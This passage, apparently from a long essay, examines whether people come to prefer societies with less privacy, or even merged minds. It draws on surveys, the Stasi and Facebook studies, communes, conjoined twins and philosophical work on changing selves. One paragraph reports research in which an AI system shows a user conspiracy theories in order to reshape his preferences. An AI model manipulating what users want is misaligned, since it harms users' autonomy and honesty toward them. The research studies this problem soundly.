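The Court noticed this danger in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It ruled that police had not carried out a search when they recorded the numbers dialled from a robbery suspect's home. But it also said that if the government announced on national television that it would enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home. If influences of this kind had "conditioned" people's expectations, the Court said, those expectations could not determine their rights. Judges would have to ask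 a normative question instead, which in practice means deciding how much privacy people ought to have. They would then be in Nussbaum's position, because they would need a view about the value of privacy that does not come from the expectations they distrust.

Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz (2017) tested whether court rulings shift people's expectations of privacy by surveying Americans before and after *Riley v. California* (2014). In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that police usually need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and made the front pages. Different samples of people answered questions about eight kinds of phone search on a five-point scale, where higher scores meant they expected more privacy.

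| When people answered | Number of people | Average expectation of privacy (1 to 5) | Searches they thought required a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expectations of privacy rose by about a fifth of a point but were back where they started a year later. The rise came only from the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the ruling, who averaged 3.19, compared with 2.88 for the others. Kugler and Strahilevitz concluded that these expectations are hard to change, and that judges can consult them without merely measuring the effect of their own rulings.

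That is good evidence against rapid adaptation to a court ruling, but much weaker evidence about life in a transparent society. Most of the people surveyed had never been arrested, so the ruling changed nothing they did from day to day. The ruling also gave people more privacy, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that a ruling in favour of the police would have been a more powerful test. They were also testing for quick changes, whereas Ana has had forty years to adapt. Kugler and Strahilevitz distinguish quick changes from a slower process, perhaps taking decades, in which police practice and popular culture gradually alter what people expect.

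In a few of their other results, expectations of privacy fell. They asked whether police would violate reasonable expectations of privacy by remotely switching on a laptop's webcam, and the average answer fell from 4.03 before the ruling to 3.75 two years after it. The average for facial recognition at a public sports event fell from 2.67 to 2.47. *Riley* probably didn't cause these declines, since it strengthened privacy and the declines did not appear in the first week. People may have been getting used to the technology, but two years of surveys cannot show that.

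Kugler and Strahilevitz also told people about the ruling at the end of the survey and then repeated the questions. Among those who had not heard of it, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the rise that the ruling itself had produced in the population. They suspected that people were repeating what they had just read. If an interviewer reminded Ana why her society abolished private rooms and then asked whether she wanted one, she might also repeat what she had just heard.

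### Resignation

An expectation is also different from a preference. Ana's uncle may expect his neighbours to watch him at dinner and still wish every evening that they wouldn't. He has adjusted his expectations and behaviour, but he still wants the privacy he lost.

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe the same state among users of digital services. They define *digital resignation* as wanting to control the information companies have about you but feeling unable to. They see this as a rational response to surveillance by companies, not a sign that people have stopped caring. They also argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness. If so, a company could help produce the resignation that it later cites as consent.

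A recent case shows why agreement can be misleading. Police had obtained about two hours of Google location records for Okello Chatrie, whom they suspected of robbing a credit union. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the government argued that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records because he had chosen to switch on the feature that collected them. In June 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court rejected this argument. The UNC School of Government reports the majority's observation that Google's requests did not describe in detail how much information it would collect, and might tell users that their phones would not work correctly without the feature. The majority also refused to treat the number of people who agree as a good measure of how voluntary their agreement is. Justice Gorsuch reached the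 same result but wanted to drop the reasonable-expectation test altogether. He would have protected the records as the user's own "papers and effects", so the right would not shrink just because people had come to expect less privacy.

Resignation and adaptation cause different problems for someone who defends a society by citing what its residents prefer. Residents who have adapted do prefer the society, but their preference may not show that it is good for them, while residents who are resigned don't prefer it. Residents may instead have made a trade. A woman might want a private room but gladly do without it because openness keeps her children safe. She still feels the loss, as Ana's uncle does, but unlike him, she would choose the arrangement again.

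One person can move between these states. The uncle may get tired of wishing for something he can't have, and begin to say that private dinners were lonely anyway. An investigator who first met him then might think he had never minded.

### Questions for an investigator

None of the following questions is decisive alone, but together they can help to separate endorsement from adaptation, resignation and trade.

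- **If you could have a private room at no cost, and nobody would think less of you, would you take it?** A resigned person will probably say yes. So may a person who has made a trade, so the investigator should also ask whether she would vote to give everyone such a room, with whatever loss of safety that involved. It is better still if the room is really available. Elster points out that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity cannot be what makes her want it.
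- **What is good about living as you do, and what would be bad about the alternative?** Contempt for private rooms, with little to say in favour of open ones, suggests sour grapes. The investigator can also check whether she applies the same standards to other kinds of secrecy.
- **Why might a sensible person want a private room?** If Ana can describe the wish to grieve or make mistakes unseen, and still doesn't share it, her preference is a comparison between two things she partly understands. If she can't think of any reason, she resembles the monk who has never known life outside the monastery.
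- **Would you still feel this way if you learned that people come to dislike whatever they can't have?** A person whose reasons are independent of this process can accept the finding and keep her view. If her preference weakens as she thinks about it, covert influence may have been supporting it. Steady confidence proves less, since she may not believe that the finding applies to her.
- **When did you start to think this?** If the uncle's low opinion of private dinners dates from the year he lost them, and he had learned nothing new about them, adaptation is a likely explanation. In a transparent society his old letters may even be on record.
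- **Do you ever try to avoid being seen?** Somebody who says she doesn't mind the cameras but takes long walks where there are none may be resigned. What she does can reveal a wish that she is unwilling to admit.

People may be unwilling to admit such a wish because in a transparent society the interview is public too. Ana's neighbours can read her answers, and if they think only guilty people want locks, she has a reason to say she is content. The investigator may therefore be unable to tell resignation from endorsement.

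Survey researchers can estimate how many people hold an opinion without asking each person to reveal it. The investigator gives half the residents four harmless statements, such as "I would like more parks", and asks only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus "I would like a room that nobody can see into". If the first group agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 per cent of residents want the room, although hardly anyone has revealed whether they do. If only 5 per cent had said so when asked directly, many of the others were hiding a wish for privacy. The investigator would still have to find out whether they were resigned to the loss or thought the benefits justified it.

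## What do people who live with less privacy or separateness report?

Some people have lived with cameras in their homes, informers among their friends, or a conjoined twin. Researchers have asked some of them how they felt and recorded how others behaved. However, nobody has lived in a fully transparent society, and no two adults have merged their minds.

### Getting used to cameras

The closest thing to an experiment is a study in Finland, *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012). The researchers put video cameras and microphones in ten homes and logged the residents' use of computers, phones, televisions and customer cards. The twelve residents filled in a monthly questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed them after six months and after a year. According to CNN, most were in their twenties and half were students.

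Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012) reports that the surveillance system caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger in all but one of the participants, though nothing as severe as depression. Their concern levelled off after about three months. One household left the study at six months because its loss of privacy had become unbearable. By CNN's count, ten of the twelve participants got used to being watched, including those who had been most critical at first.

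The residents did not get used to everything the researchers had installed, and all but one changed their behaviour to escape it. Some gave up a favourite activity or hid it from the sensors, and some went to internet cafés to use a computer that nobody was logging. The researchers think this is why concern levelled off. Suppose a woman's discomfort falls from 8 out of 10 to 3 once she undresses only where the camera can't see her and writes personal emails in a café. Her 3 describes life with a few hiding places, which a transparent society would remove. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence for CNN's inference that privacy may not be so valuable after all.

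Any unexpected social event could also upset these arrangements. Oulasvirta and colleagues say that people can gradually get used to surveillance "even if they oppose it", as Ana's uncle did.

The experiment differed from a transparent society in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers could watch the residents, but the residents could not watch them. The residents also did not get safer streets or more honest officials in return, so their complaints are weak evidence of whether they would have accepted the trade. On the other hand, they especially feared that their friends, employers or the authorities would see the recordings, and in a transparent society all of these people could. The residents did find surveillance less threatening when they knew who was watching and why, which gives some support to Brin's view that openness about the watchers helps.

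All twelve participants had answered an internet advertisement, and people who would hate having cameras at home rarely volunteer for them. Even if the researchers had picked twelve people at random, a result of ten out of twelve would be compatible with a true figure from about 55 to 95 per cent.

### Informers among friends

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers more than on cameras. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together more than 1 per cent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Most people knew that informers existed but didn't know who they were.

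*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether Stasi surveillance had lasting effects. It compares people who, just before the Berlin Wall fell, lived in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, and uses a long-running household survey to follow them even if they later moved. The East German government decided almost everything centrally, but each district's Stasi office chose its own methods, so two such counties could be alike in most ways and have quite different numbers of informers. A simple comparison of places with many and few informers could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented.

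In the average county, about 0.38 per cent of people were active informers, and one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) was 0.14 percentage points. One standard deviation more informers had these effects after reunification:

- Trust in strangers, which the survey measured in 2003 and 2008, was lower by 0.1 of a standard deviation.
- Negative reciprocity, a readiness to retaliate against people who treat one badly, was higher by 0.18 of a standard deviation.
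- Income was lower by 84 euros a month.
- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

The effect on trust is small for any one person. If trust follows a bell curve, a person of average trust from the more heavily watched county would be at about the 46th percentile in the other county. But people were still less trusting more than a decade after the Stasi had gone. Lichter and colleagues also found persistently lower trust in the version they published in an economics journal in 2021.

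The Stasi study shows that surveillance can do damage that people may not notice while they live with it. A man who told an interviewer in 1985 that he had stopped thinking about the Stasi might have been sincere and might also have become less able to trust his colleagues. A defender of the transparent society can fairly object that the Stasi was its opposite, because the watchers were secret and answered to nobody, and the state used their reports to ruin careers. The study also can't separate the effect of being observed from the effect of being betrayed by a friend, and only the first would be common in a transparent society.

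Emigration from East Germany shows why counting who stays can be a misleading measure of contentment. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, or roughly 1.5 per cent a year. After the government built the Wall in 1961, only about 0.1 per cent left each year for the next 27 years. People left for many reasons besides surveillance. But emigration fell because soldiers had orders to shoot people who tried to cross the border, so the drop does not show that East Germans had become more content.

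### Sharing less online

Facebook's first members were more like citizens of a transparent society, because they joined voluntarily and could see one another's profiles. *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) follows 5,076 early members of the Carnegie Mellon University network, mostly undergraduates. Between 2005 and 2011, the researchers repeatedly recorded what these members showed to a stranger in the same network. The table gives the percentage who showed each item.

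| Item | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 86 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Phone number | 34 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| High school | 86 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Home town | 79 | 14 | 33 | 41 |
| Favourite music | 67 | 14 | 37 | 36 |

For four years, people who had started out very open hid more and more. Over 98 per cent of them still belonged to the university's network in 2011, so they had not tired of the site, and they seem to have told their friends more than before. They wanted to control who knew what, which is why Rachels thought people need privacy.

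The students could have made all these changes without coming to value privacy more. Facebook began admitting people from outside universities in 2006, so students had to take parents and employers into account. They were also getting older, and someone looking for work has more reason to hide her political views than someone looking for friends.

The figures for 2010 need a different explanation. Facebook redesigned its privacy settings in December 2009 and introduced a new kind of linked profile the following April, and Stutzman and colleagues think these changes caused the sudden increase in openness about schools, home towns and tastes. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Facebook did not tell users its new privacy tool would override some of their earlier choices. Many people did not or could not change the settings back, so someone who compared only 2009 with 2011 might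 wrongly conclude that people had become more relaxed about sharing their home towns.

When members shared something with friends, they also shared it with Facebook and often with the makers of its apps, sometimes without realising it. They could see each other but not what the company did with the information.

Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, found a similar trend in more than three million answers to online marketing surveys from 2001 to 2008. Each survey asked people their income and let them answer "Prefer not to say". On average 13 to 15 per cent refused, and the refusal rate rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year. People had always refused more often after questions about money or health, but over time they came to refuse almost as often after questions about films or detergent.

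That change explains only about a quarter of the increase. The surveys did not follow individuals, so Goldfarb and Tucker can't rule out that the people who answered in 2008 differed in kind from those who answered in 2001. Some evidence also points the other way, since those who spent the most time online were the most willing to state their incomes, and this did not change over the years. Long exposure may have made them comfortable, or people who care little about privacy may spend more time online.

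Response rates to official US surveys have fallen for three decades. In *Privacy and Survey Response*, Dallman and Totty (2025) consider privacy concerns as a possible cause.

Recent polls find much worry about privacy among people who live with the technology anyway. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71 per cent of 5,119 US adults expected artificial intelligence to make their personal information less secure, and 3 per cent expected it to make it more secure. In addition, 35 per cent said they had a smart speaker, which listens for spoken commands, though as few as 6 per cent of adults may be in both the worried group and the group with speakers. Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026) reports another poll, in which 74 per cent worried about the personal data the government holds.

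As 9to5Mac (2023) reported, 67 per cent of Americans in an earlier Pew survey said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, up from 59 per cent in 2019. And 73 per cent felt they had little or no control over it, slightly fewer than before. These people may be resigned to losing privacy, but they can hardly be endorsing an arrangement they don't understand.

Younger people seem more relaxed about privacy. In YouGov figures published in January 2026, 74 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over prioritised data privacy, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 18 to 29. A single poll can't show whether the young will always care less or will care more as they age, though a defender of the transparent society might expect the difference to last because they grew up with smartphones. Nearly two decades ago, Goldfarb and Tucker also found that people of 45 were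 4.6 percentage points more likely than people of 25 to hide their incomes, but the young became more guarded over the period too. The Carnegie Mellon students were open in 2005 but hid most of their details within four years.

### Communities without secrets

Members of some communes gave up more privacy than Facebook users do. The Saint-Simonians, followers of the French thinker Henri de Saint-Simon, founded one after his death in 1825. They believed that a community could have no secrets, so they made regular confession essential to living together. According to Anders and Reinecke, this backfired when the confessions, usually about who was sleeping with whom, became common knowledge and destroyed what solidarity the commune had. The authorities also outlawed the commune, so it is hard to tell how much damage the confessions did by themselves. Members had also kept their affairs secret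 until they confessed. In a society that had always been open, the affairs might have been less shocking or less common.

The Oneida Community in New York State lasted much longer. John Humphrey Noyes, a radical preacher, founded it in 1848, and at its height it had about 300 members. They owned everything in common, and every man was regarded as married to every woman. They discouraged exclusive love between two adults and between parents and their children, who lived in a separate wing from early childhood. In a practice called mutual criticism, from which Noyes was largely exempt, a member sat in silence while others listed the faults in his character. Many members said that it did them good.

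In 1879 the community gave up its form of marriage, and soon afterwards it became an ordinary company. Local clergymen had been threatening legal action, and Noyes had fled to Canada. But there was also pressure from inside, much of it from younger members who had grown up there and wanted husbands and wives of their own. Their parents had chosen the community because they shared its religious beliefs, but growing up in it did not make the children want it. Even so, many stayed in the same house and worked for the new company, so they had not rejected communal life as a whole.

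The kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, tried something similar on a much larger scale. For several decades, most of them had children sleep in communal children's houses from infancy. Parents spent a few hours with them in the afternoon or evening, and at night one or two adults on duty listened for crying. This was meant to free mothers for other work and to raise children who belonged to the whole group.

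In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, Abraham Sagi and colleagues (1994) compared 23 infants who slept in children's houses with 25 from kibbutzim where children slept at home. They used a standard test in which a mother briefly leaves her child in an unfamiliar room and then returns. A securely attached child seeks her out and calms down quickly. In the home-sleeping group, 80 per cent of infants were secure, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept in children's houses. The groups were small, but both had communal day care of similar quality, and mothers and infants played together in similar ways, so sleeping in children's houses is a plausible cause of the difference.

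Growing up on a kibbutz may also have affected individuality. In *The Children of the Dream* (1969), Bruno Bettelheim described adolescents who were loyal, hard-working and rarely delinquent, but who found it difficult to hold an opinion that their group did not share. He based this mostly on a stay of several weeks at one kibbutz, and later researchers have found much less to distinguish kibbutz children from others, so his account is little more than a suggestion.

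By the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had stopped having children sleep in communal children's houses. Parents, especially mothers, wanted their children at home, and many of those parents had slept in children's houses themselves. Their choice is unusually good evidence because they had lived in the arrangement since birth, had been taught that it was right, and voted to end it when they had the power to keep it. But it is evidence about closeness between parents and children more than about privacy, and it is not decisive even about that, because kibbutz members were also losing faith in collective life generally and many kibbutzim were deep in debt. When Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, some parents brought their children home for safety and never sent them back.

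The Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, have kept their property in common for most of the time since the sixteenth century. Nearly all members were born into the group, and most stay. Their success shows that people can be content for generations without private property. But each family has its own apartment, so the Hutterites provide little evidence about whether people could also be content without private rooms.

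### Shared bodies

Conjoined twins have almost no physical privacy from each other. The historian Alice Dreger reviewed their lives in *One of Us* (2004) and found that those who grow up joined almost never want to be surgically separated, though outsiders usually assume they do. Lori and George Schappell, American twins who were joined at the head and lived to 62, said they saw nothing to fix.

Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian sisters joined at the head, were an exception. They had studied law together, but Laleh wanted to be a journalist. In 2003, at the age of 29, they still wanted separate lives enough to have surgery to separate them, although doctors had warned that it might kill them, and both died.

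The other twins might refuse surgery because it could kill or disable one or both of them, even if they would rather have been born separate. They might also refuse because they love the life they have, but twins whom surgeons separated in infancy might be equally glad of theirs. Dreger's evidence strongly challenges the assumption that conjoined twins must be miserable, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that being joined is better, which she does not claim.

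Conjoined twins also find ways to keep some of the independence they appear to have lost, even though they have almost no time alone. The Schappells had two bedrooms and spent alternate nights in each. Chang and Eng Bunker, the nineteenth-century brothers who gave rise to the term "Siamese twins", married two sisters and kept two houses. They moved between the houses every three days, and each brother decided what they did in his own house.

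Most conjoined twins have entirely separate brains, so they are closer to citizens of an extreme transparent society than to members of a hivemind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who share some sensations, are the exception. They were born in British Columbia in 2006 with a bridge of tissue between their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. Doctors decided it would be too dangerous to separate them. Most of what the public knows about their abilities comes from their family, their doctors and visiting journalists, and scientists have published very little controlled testing. The claim that they share some sensations seems well supported, but it is much less certain how much they share or whether they can pass each other complete thoughts.

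The twins still have different tastes, so in Danaher and Petersen's terms they have some phenomenological unity without much rational unity. But neither has ever been separate, so if they said they loved being joined, they would, like the monk who has never left his monastery, be judging their life without having experienced the alternative.

### What differed between the cases

The table sets out the conditions in which people lived and what they did.

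| Case | Did they choose it? | Who could observe whom? | Could they leave? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish households | Yes | Researchers observed residents | Yes | Most got used to it, but hid things; one household left |
| East Germans | No | The state secretly observed citizens | Hardly, after 1961 | Distrust outlasted the surveillance |
| Early Facebook members | Yes | Members saw each other; the company saw everyone | Yes | Nearly all stayed, but hid more from strangers |
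| Oneida | The founders did; their children did not | Members criticised each other, but rarely the leader | Yes, as adults | Younger members wanted marriage |
| Kibbutz children | No | Carers and other children saw them day and night | Not until they grew up | As parents, many brought their own children home |
| Conjoined twins | No | Each twin is always with the other | Only by dangerous surgery | Nearly all want to stay joined |

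People adapted in most of these cases, but they usually kept or invented some way to be unobserved. The Finnish residents went to cafés, the Facebook members changed their settings, and the Schappells took turns with their bedrooms. So there is good evidence that people can be content with much less privacy than most of us have now, but hardly any that they can be content with none.

The wish for privacy or a separate life often came back when people's lives changed. The Facebook members acquired a new audience, the young people at Oneida wanted to marry, and the kibbutz parents had babies. A survey before these changes might have found nearly everyone satisfied. The Finnish study lasted a year, and most of its subjects had no children and no career to protect, so it could easily have missed such a change.

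The cases fit the idea that people accept observation more readily when it is mutual, but they can't establish it, because mutual observation usually came together with choice. The Carnegie Mellon students chose to join Facebook, while the East Germans had no say in whether the Stasi watched them. None of the cases was fully mutual, either. Facebook had far more information about its members than they had about Facebook, and at Oneida the person with the most power faced the least criticism.

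When people are free to leave a community, the reports of those who stay are easier to trust but less representative of everyone who tried it. Suppose 100 people join a commune and 50 leave within five years, mostly because they can't bear the lack of privacy. If 45 of those who remain are content, a visitor will find that 90 per cent are content, although the commune suited fewer than half of the people who joined. If nobody can leave, the visitor will meet all 100, but some may be afraid to complain, and others may have stopped wanting privacy because they can't have it.

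Oneida and the kibbutzim avoid both problems best, because people who were born there later gained the power to change things. Most of them had not chosen to join, and their votes had consequences, unlike answers to an interviewer. In both places they kept much of their communal life but went back to having families of their own. That counts against the expectation that people will come to prefer whatever they grow up with. It doesn't show that they would have rejected every form of openness, because they wanted to have particular people to themselves, not to be unobserved.

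There is almost no testimony about life in a hivemind. The Hogans share some experience, but they are only two people, and they were born joined. An adult who merged with another person could miss the decades she had spent alone in her own mind, but no one has yet been in a position to report whether she would.

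## Whose preferences count when before and after disagree?

Suppose adults could merge, and Ines is deciding whether to join a small hivemind whose members keep some of their individuality. She dislikes the idea, but she knows from the reliable reports of people much like her that she would come to love it if she joined. She also knows that if she stayed out, she would stay as happy as she is now. The table shows how she would rate each life on a scale of 0 to 10.

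| | Her rating now | Her rating while living that way |
|---|---|---|
| Staying separate | 8 | 8 |
| Joining | 2 | 9 |

Neither Ines nor her later self is mistaken about the facts. Joining would change her values, so more information would not make the two ratings agree. Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer it to the other. Her case is extreme, but the same problem arises in ordinary lives. Bricker noted in *Prudence* (1980) that people change throughout their lives, and that what someone thinks good at one time may conflict radically with what they think good at another.

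One way to combine the ratings is a weighted average, with a weight of w (from 0 to 1) on her present self's ratings and 1 − w on her later self's. Staying scores 8 whatever w is. Joining scores 2w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 7w, which is more than 8 only if w is below 1/7. The threshold is low because her later self rates joining only one point higher than staying, while her present self rates it six points lower. Philosophers disagree about what w should be.

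### Letting the present self decide

If only present preferences count, w is 1 and Ines should stay separate. The best argument for this is that people have to choose by the values they have. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks what it would mean to value something if you would happily adopt radically different values just because you could satisfy them better. Ines can't care very much about her independence if she would give it up for anything she could learn to like.

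Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, adds that our ideals still apply to us if we stop holding them. He wants to be honest in the future even if he no longer cares about honesty by then. If Ines values a separate mind in this way, telling her that she would soon stop missing it doesn't answer her objection.

Ines's present preferences might still favour joining if she wished she were different, for example, less guarded. Pettigrew describes a man, Giang, who values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, and could learn to by spending time with a funny friend. But Pettigrew doubts that such wishes should be decisive. They often change along with a person's other preferences, and someone whose wishes about herself conflict with her tastes can reasonably revise either.

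Bykvist gives the hardest case for this position. An unmarried man rates being married at 8 and staying single at 6. If he married, he would develop perfectionist standards and rate his married life at −2. He knows this, but he still wants to marry because he thinks marriage is sacred. If his present preferences decide, marrying is better for him, even though he would dislike being married and likes being single. The same would be true of someone who dreamed of joining a hivemind but would hate being in it.

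Letting the present self decide also protects people less than it seems to. Ines would refuse to merge today, but she might agree to share her sense of taste for an afternoon, and afterwards object slightly less to sharing. After fifty such steps, each of which she wanted when she took it, she could be fully merged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case by Warren Quinn, in which a man receives $10,000 every time he turns up a pain device by an amount he barely notices. He can never turn it down, and he may end up in such agony that he would gladly return the money to end it. Unlike him, Ines would not know that something had gone wrong, because she would have lost the preferences that made her refuse.

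### Letting each life's own self decide

A different view is that the person living a life should judge it. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. This is a joke because his present disgust is irrelevant to how much he would enjoy broccoli later, and he would still want to enjoy his food.

Bykvist applies this reasoning even when people's values change. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) he argues that what you prudentially ought to do doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. We should compare how much Ines would like being a member if she were one (9) with how much she would like being separate if she were separate (8), so she should join. Her present rating of 2 doesn't count, so w is 0.

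This rule has the advantage of giving the same answer whatever she does. If we went by the preferences she ends up with, joining would be better for her if she joined and staying would be better if she stayed, which wouldn't help her decide.

But under Bykvist's rule, a life can also be better for someone who would always rank it second. Suppose a man living separately would rate that life at 0, or neutral, and joining at −2. If he joined, he would rate his life as a member at 6 and a separate life at 8. He would prefer to be separate in either case, but by Bykvist's rule joining is better for him, because he would like life as a member if he joined and would only be indifferent to a separate life if he led one. If Bykvist is right, a society can be good for people who would rather live elsewhere, so preferring a society is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well in it.

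The rule also doesn't quite fit someone like Ines, because Bykvist assumes, to keep his model simple, that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. He admits that he has not dealt with conflicts across time. If Ines joined at forty, she would have wanted to be separate for forty years and would then be glad for years that she was not.

We could extend the rule by judging each moment according to the person's values at that moment, but Pettigrew gives a counterexample. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she would care only about having finished it, and once she had finished it, she would no longer care. She would never get what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so the extended rule gives her no reason to write the novel. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it.

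### The incentive to change people

The most serious objection to counting only later preferences is that it rewards whoever can change people most thoroughly. Suppose one planner makes a city safer and friendlier without altering anyone's values, and its residents' ratings of their lives rise from 8 to 9. Another planner moves people into bare cells and alters their brains so that they rate life there at 10. If only later preferences count, the second planner has done better. Altering people only partly would work less well for him, because residents who kept some of their old standards would rate the cells lower. If altering people is also cheaper than improving their lives, he has a strong incentive to alter them instead.

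Bykvist can reply that he counts only preferences that are rational, informed and autonomous. That rules out the cells, but its implications for Ines are less clear. Joining would change her values by giving her other people's feelings, which might be more like an education or more like brain surgery. Her present and later selves may also disagree about which it is, so we need a standard other than their preferences to decide which changes are legitimate.

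*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem for AI systems that can influence what their users want. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. If the system scores every moment by Bob's preferences at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Scoring everything by his final preferences favors conversion even more. Using his initial preferences would protect him, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows the system to act only if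 every self the user could become would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing, and often the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They conclude that there may be no correct way to define the best action when preferences change, though they hope that AI systems can still make acceptable trade-offs, as people do when they help one another.

The same unanimity requirement would keep Ines out of the hivemind, because her present self rates joining at only 2. It would allow an arrangement she welcomed both before and after, and her approval at both times would be good evidence for that arrangement. But it gives a veto to whichever self likes the change least. A man raised to despise foreigners could block a change that would make him friendlier, even if every later version of him would be grateful for it.

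### Counting every self

A compromise is to give some weight to all of a person's preferences, including past ones. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Derek Parfit recalls that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he kept wanting it. He later lost the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. R. M. Hare wondered whether a classical scholar who is offered a job as an engine driver should give any weight to having wanted that job as a boy. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

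Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, who is unsure whether to go to university. Her late grandmother gave up her own interests to teach Roshni and hoped she would go. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Pettigrew thinks a person's earlier selves can have a similar claim, because they too made sacrifices that benefit her now. He treats a person as something like a group whose members are her selves at different times, and a fair group does not ignore members' preferences just because they came earlier.

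Whether Ines counts her past selves could change the result. Suppose she is forty, has always rated the two lives as she does now, and gives every year of her life equal weight. Joining would beat staying only if she expected to spend more than 240 years as a member, so that her forty years as a separate person made up less than a seventh of the total. If she ignored the past, decades of later approval would outweigh her present preference, and joining would easily win.

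The hardest cases for this view are ambitions like the boy's, which the man seems to have no reason at all to fulfil, so the weights have to vary. Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that determine these weights. He rejects the idea that we must weigh all our selves equally, since a person who did so might feel alienated from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves with whom we share more, such as memories, beliefs and values. This draws on Parfit's idea of *psychological connectedness*, which is how much two selves' mental lives overlap.

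Suppose Ines ignores the past, gives her present self a weight of 1, and gives each of forty future years as a member a weight equal to its connectedness to her now. If connectedness is 0.1, the future years have a combined weight of 4, so her present self's share of the total, w, is 1/5 and joining scores 7.6. If connectedness is 0.2, the combined weight is 8, so w is 1/9 and joining scores about 8.2. Her future self is equally enthusiastic in both cases, but that enthusiasm doesn't justify joining in the first because her future self is less connected to her present self.

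This weakens the incentive to change people thoroughly, since a planner who replaced nearly all of someone's values would gain approval that hardly counted. But it also discounts the gratitude of people who have changed greatly for the better. A woman who escapes from a cult may share few values with her former self, but that is no reason to take her judgement of the cult less seriously.

Before weighing old preferences against new ones, we should check that the person's preferences have really changed. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religion but, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. Some philosophers think his past values should count here. Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds those values and fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, another atheist, is converted by days spent in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*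 and is then fatally injured in an accident. Few people would object to her calling a priest. If a dying man who had always prized his solitude asked to merge so that he would not die alone, we would have to find out whether he was more like Bill or Brenda.

### Does a 9 mean the same thing to both selves?

The calculations assume that Ines's ratings before and after joining are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining ratings from different scales to averaging the Earth's temperature with Celsius readings from one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings from the other. If the later self's 9 corresponds to only 7 on the present scale, joining scores 7 − 5w and never beats staying. If it corresponds to 20, joining beats staying whenever w is below 2/3. A hivemind might make people give high ratings more readily, or it might let them feel things too intense for the old scale to measure.

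We can measure how strongly a person wants something by the risks she would take to get it, but this only lets us compare her desires with one another. To compare two people, economists sometimes set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who imagined worse and worse tortures would raise the value this scale gives his lemon ice cream. Members of a hivemind might instead score an ordinary happy day lower, because they could imagine joys that no separate person could. Another method is to imagine being each self in turn, but Ines can hardly do that if merging is a transformative experience. Pettigrew thinks that none of the standard methods works for comparing different selves, but that a related one does.

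Bykvist is less worried, because we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also points out that a common scale is unnecessary when a person would like one life and dislike the other. That covers many choices between a good society and a miserable one, but not Ines's choice, because she would like both of her lives. A defender of a proposed utopia will also often be addressing people who are already fairly happy.

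### Can a merged mind speak for its former members?

So far, Ines has survived to give her later rating. Suppose instead that she and 999 other people dissolve completely into one mind, which rates its life at 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a collective can have preferences, so the 9 may be a genuine preference. But we can't simply enter it in the table as Ines's rating. Bykvist's model excludes lives in which the person doesn't exist, so if she has ceased to exist, we can't use his rule to judge whether dissolving was better for her.

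Someone might reply that Ines has survived in the way that matters. As Pettigrew explains, Parfit thought that when we wonder whether we will survive a disaster, we care less about whether the same person will exist afterwards than about whether someone will have strong psychological connections to us. The collective might remember everything Ines ever did, even though it would also remember everything the others did and her memories would be only about a thousandth of the total.

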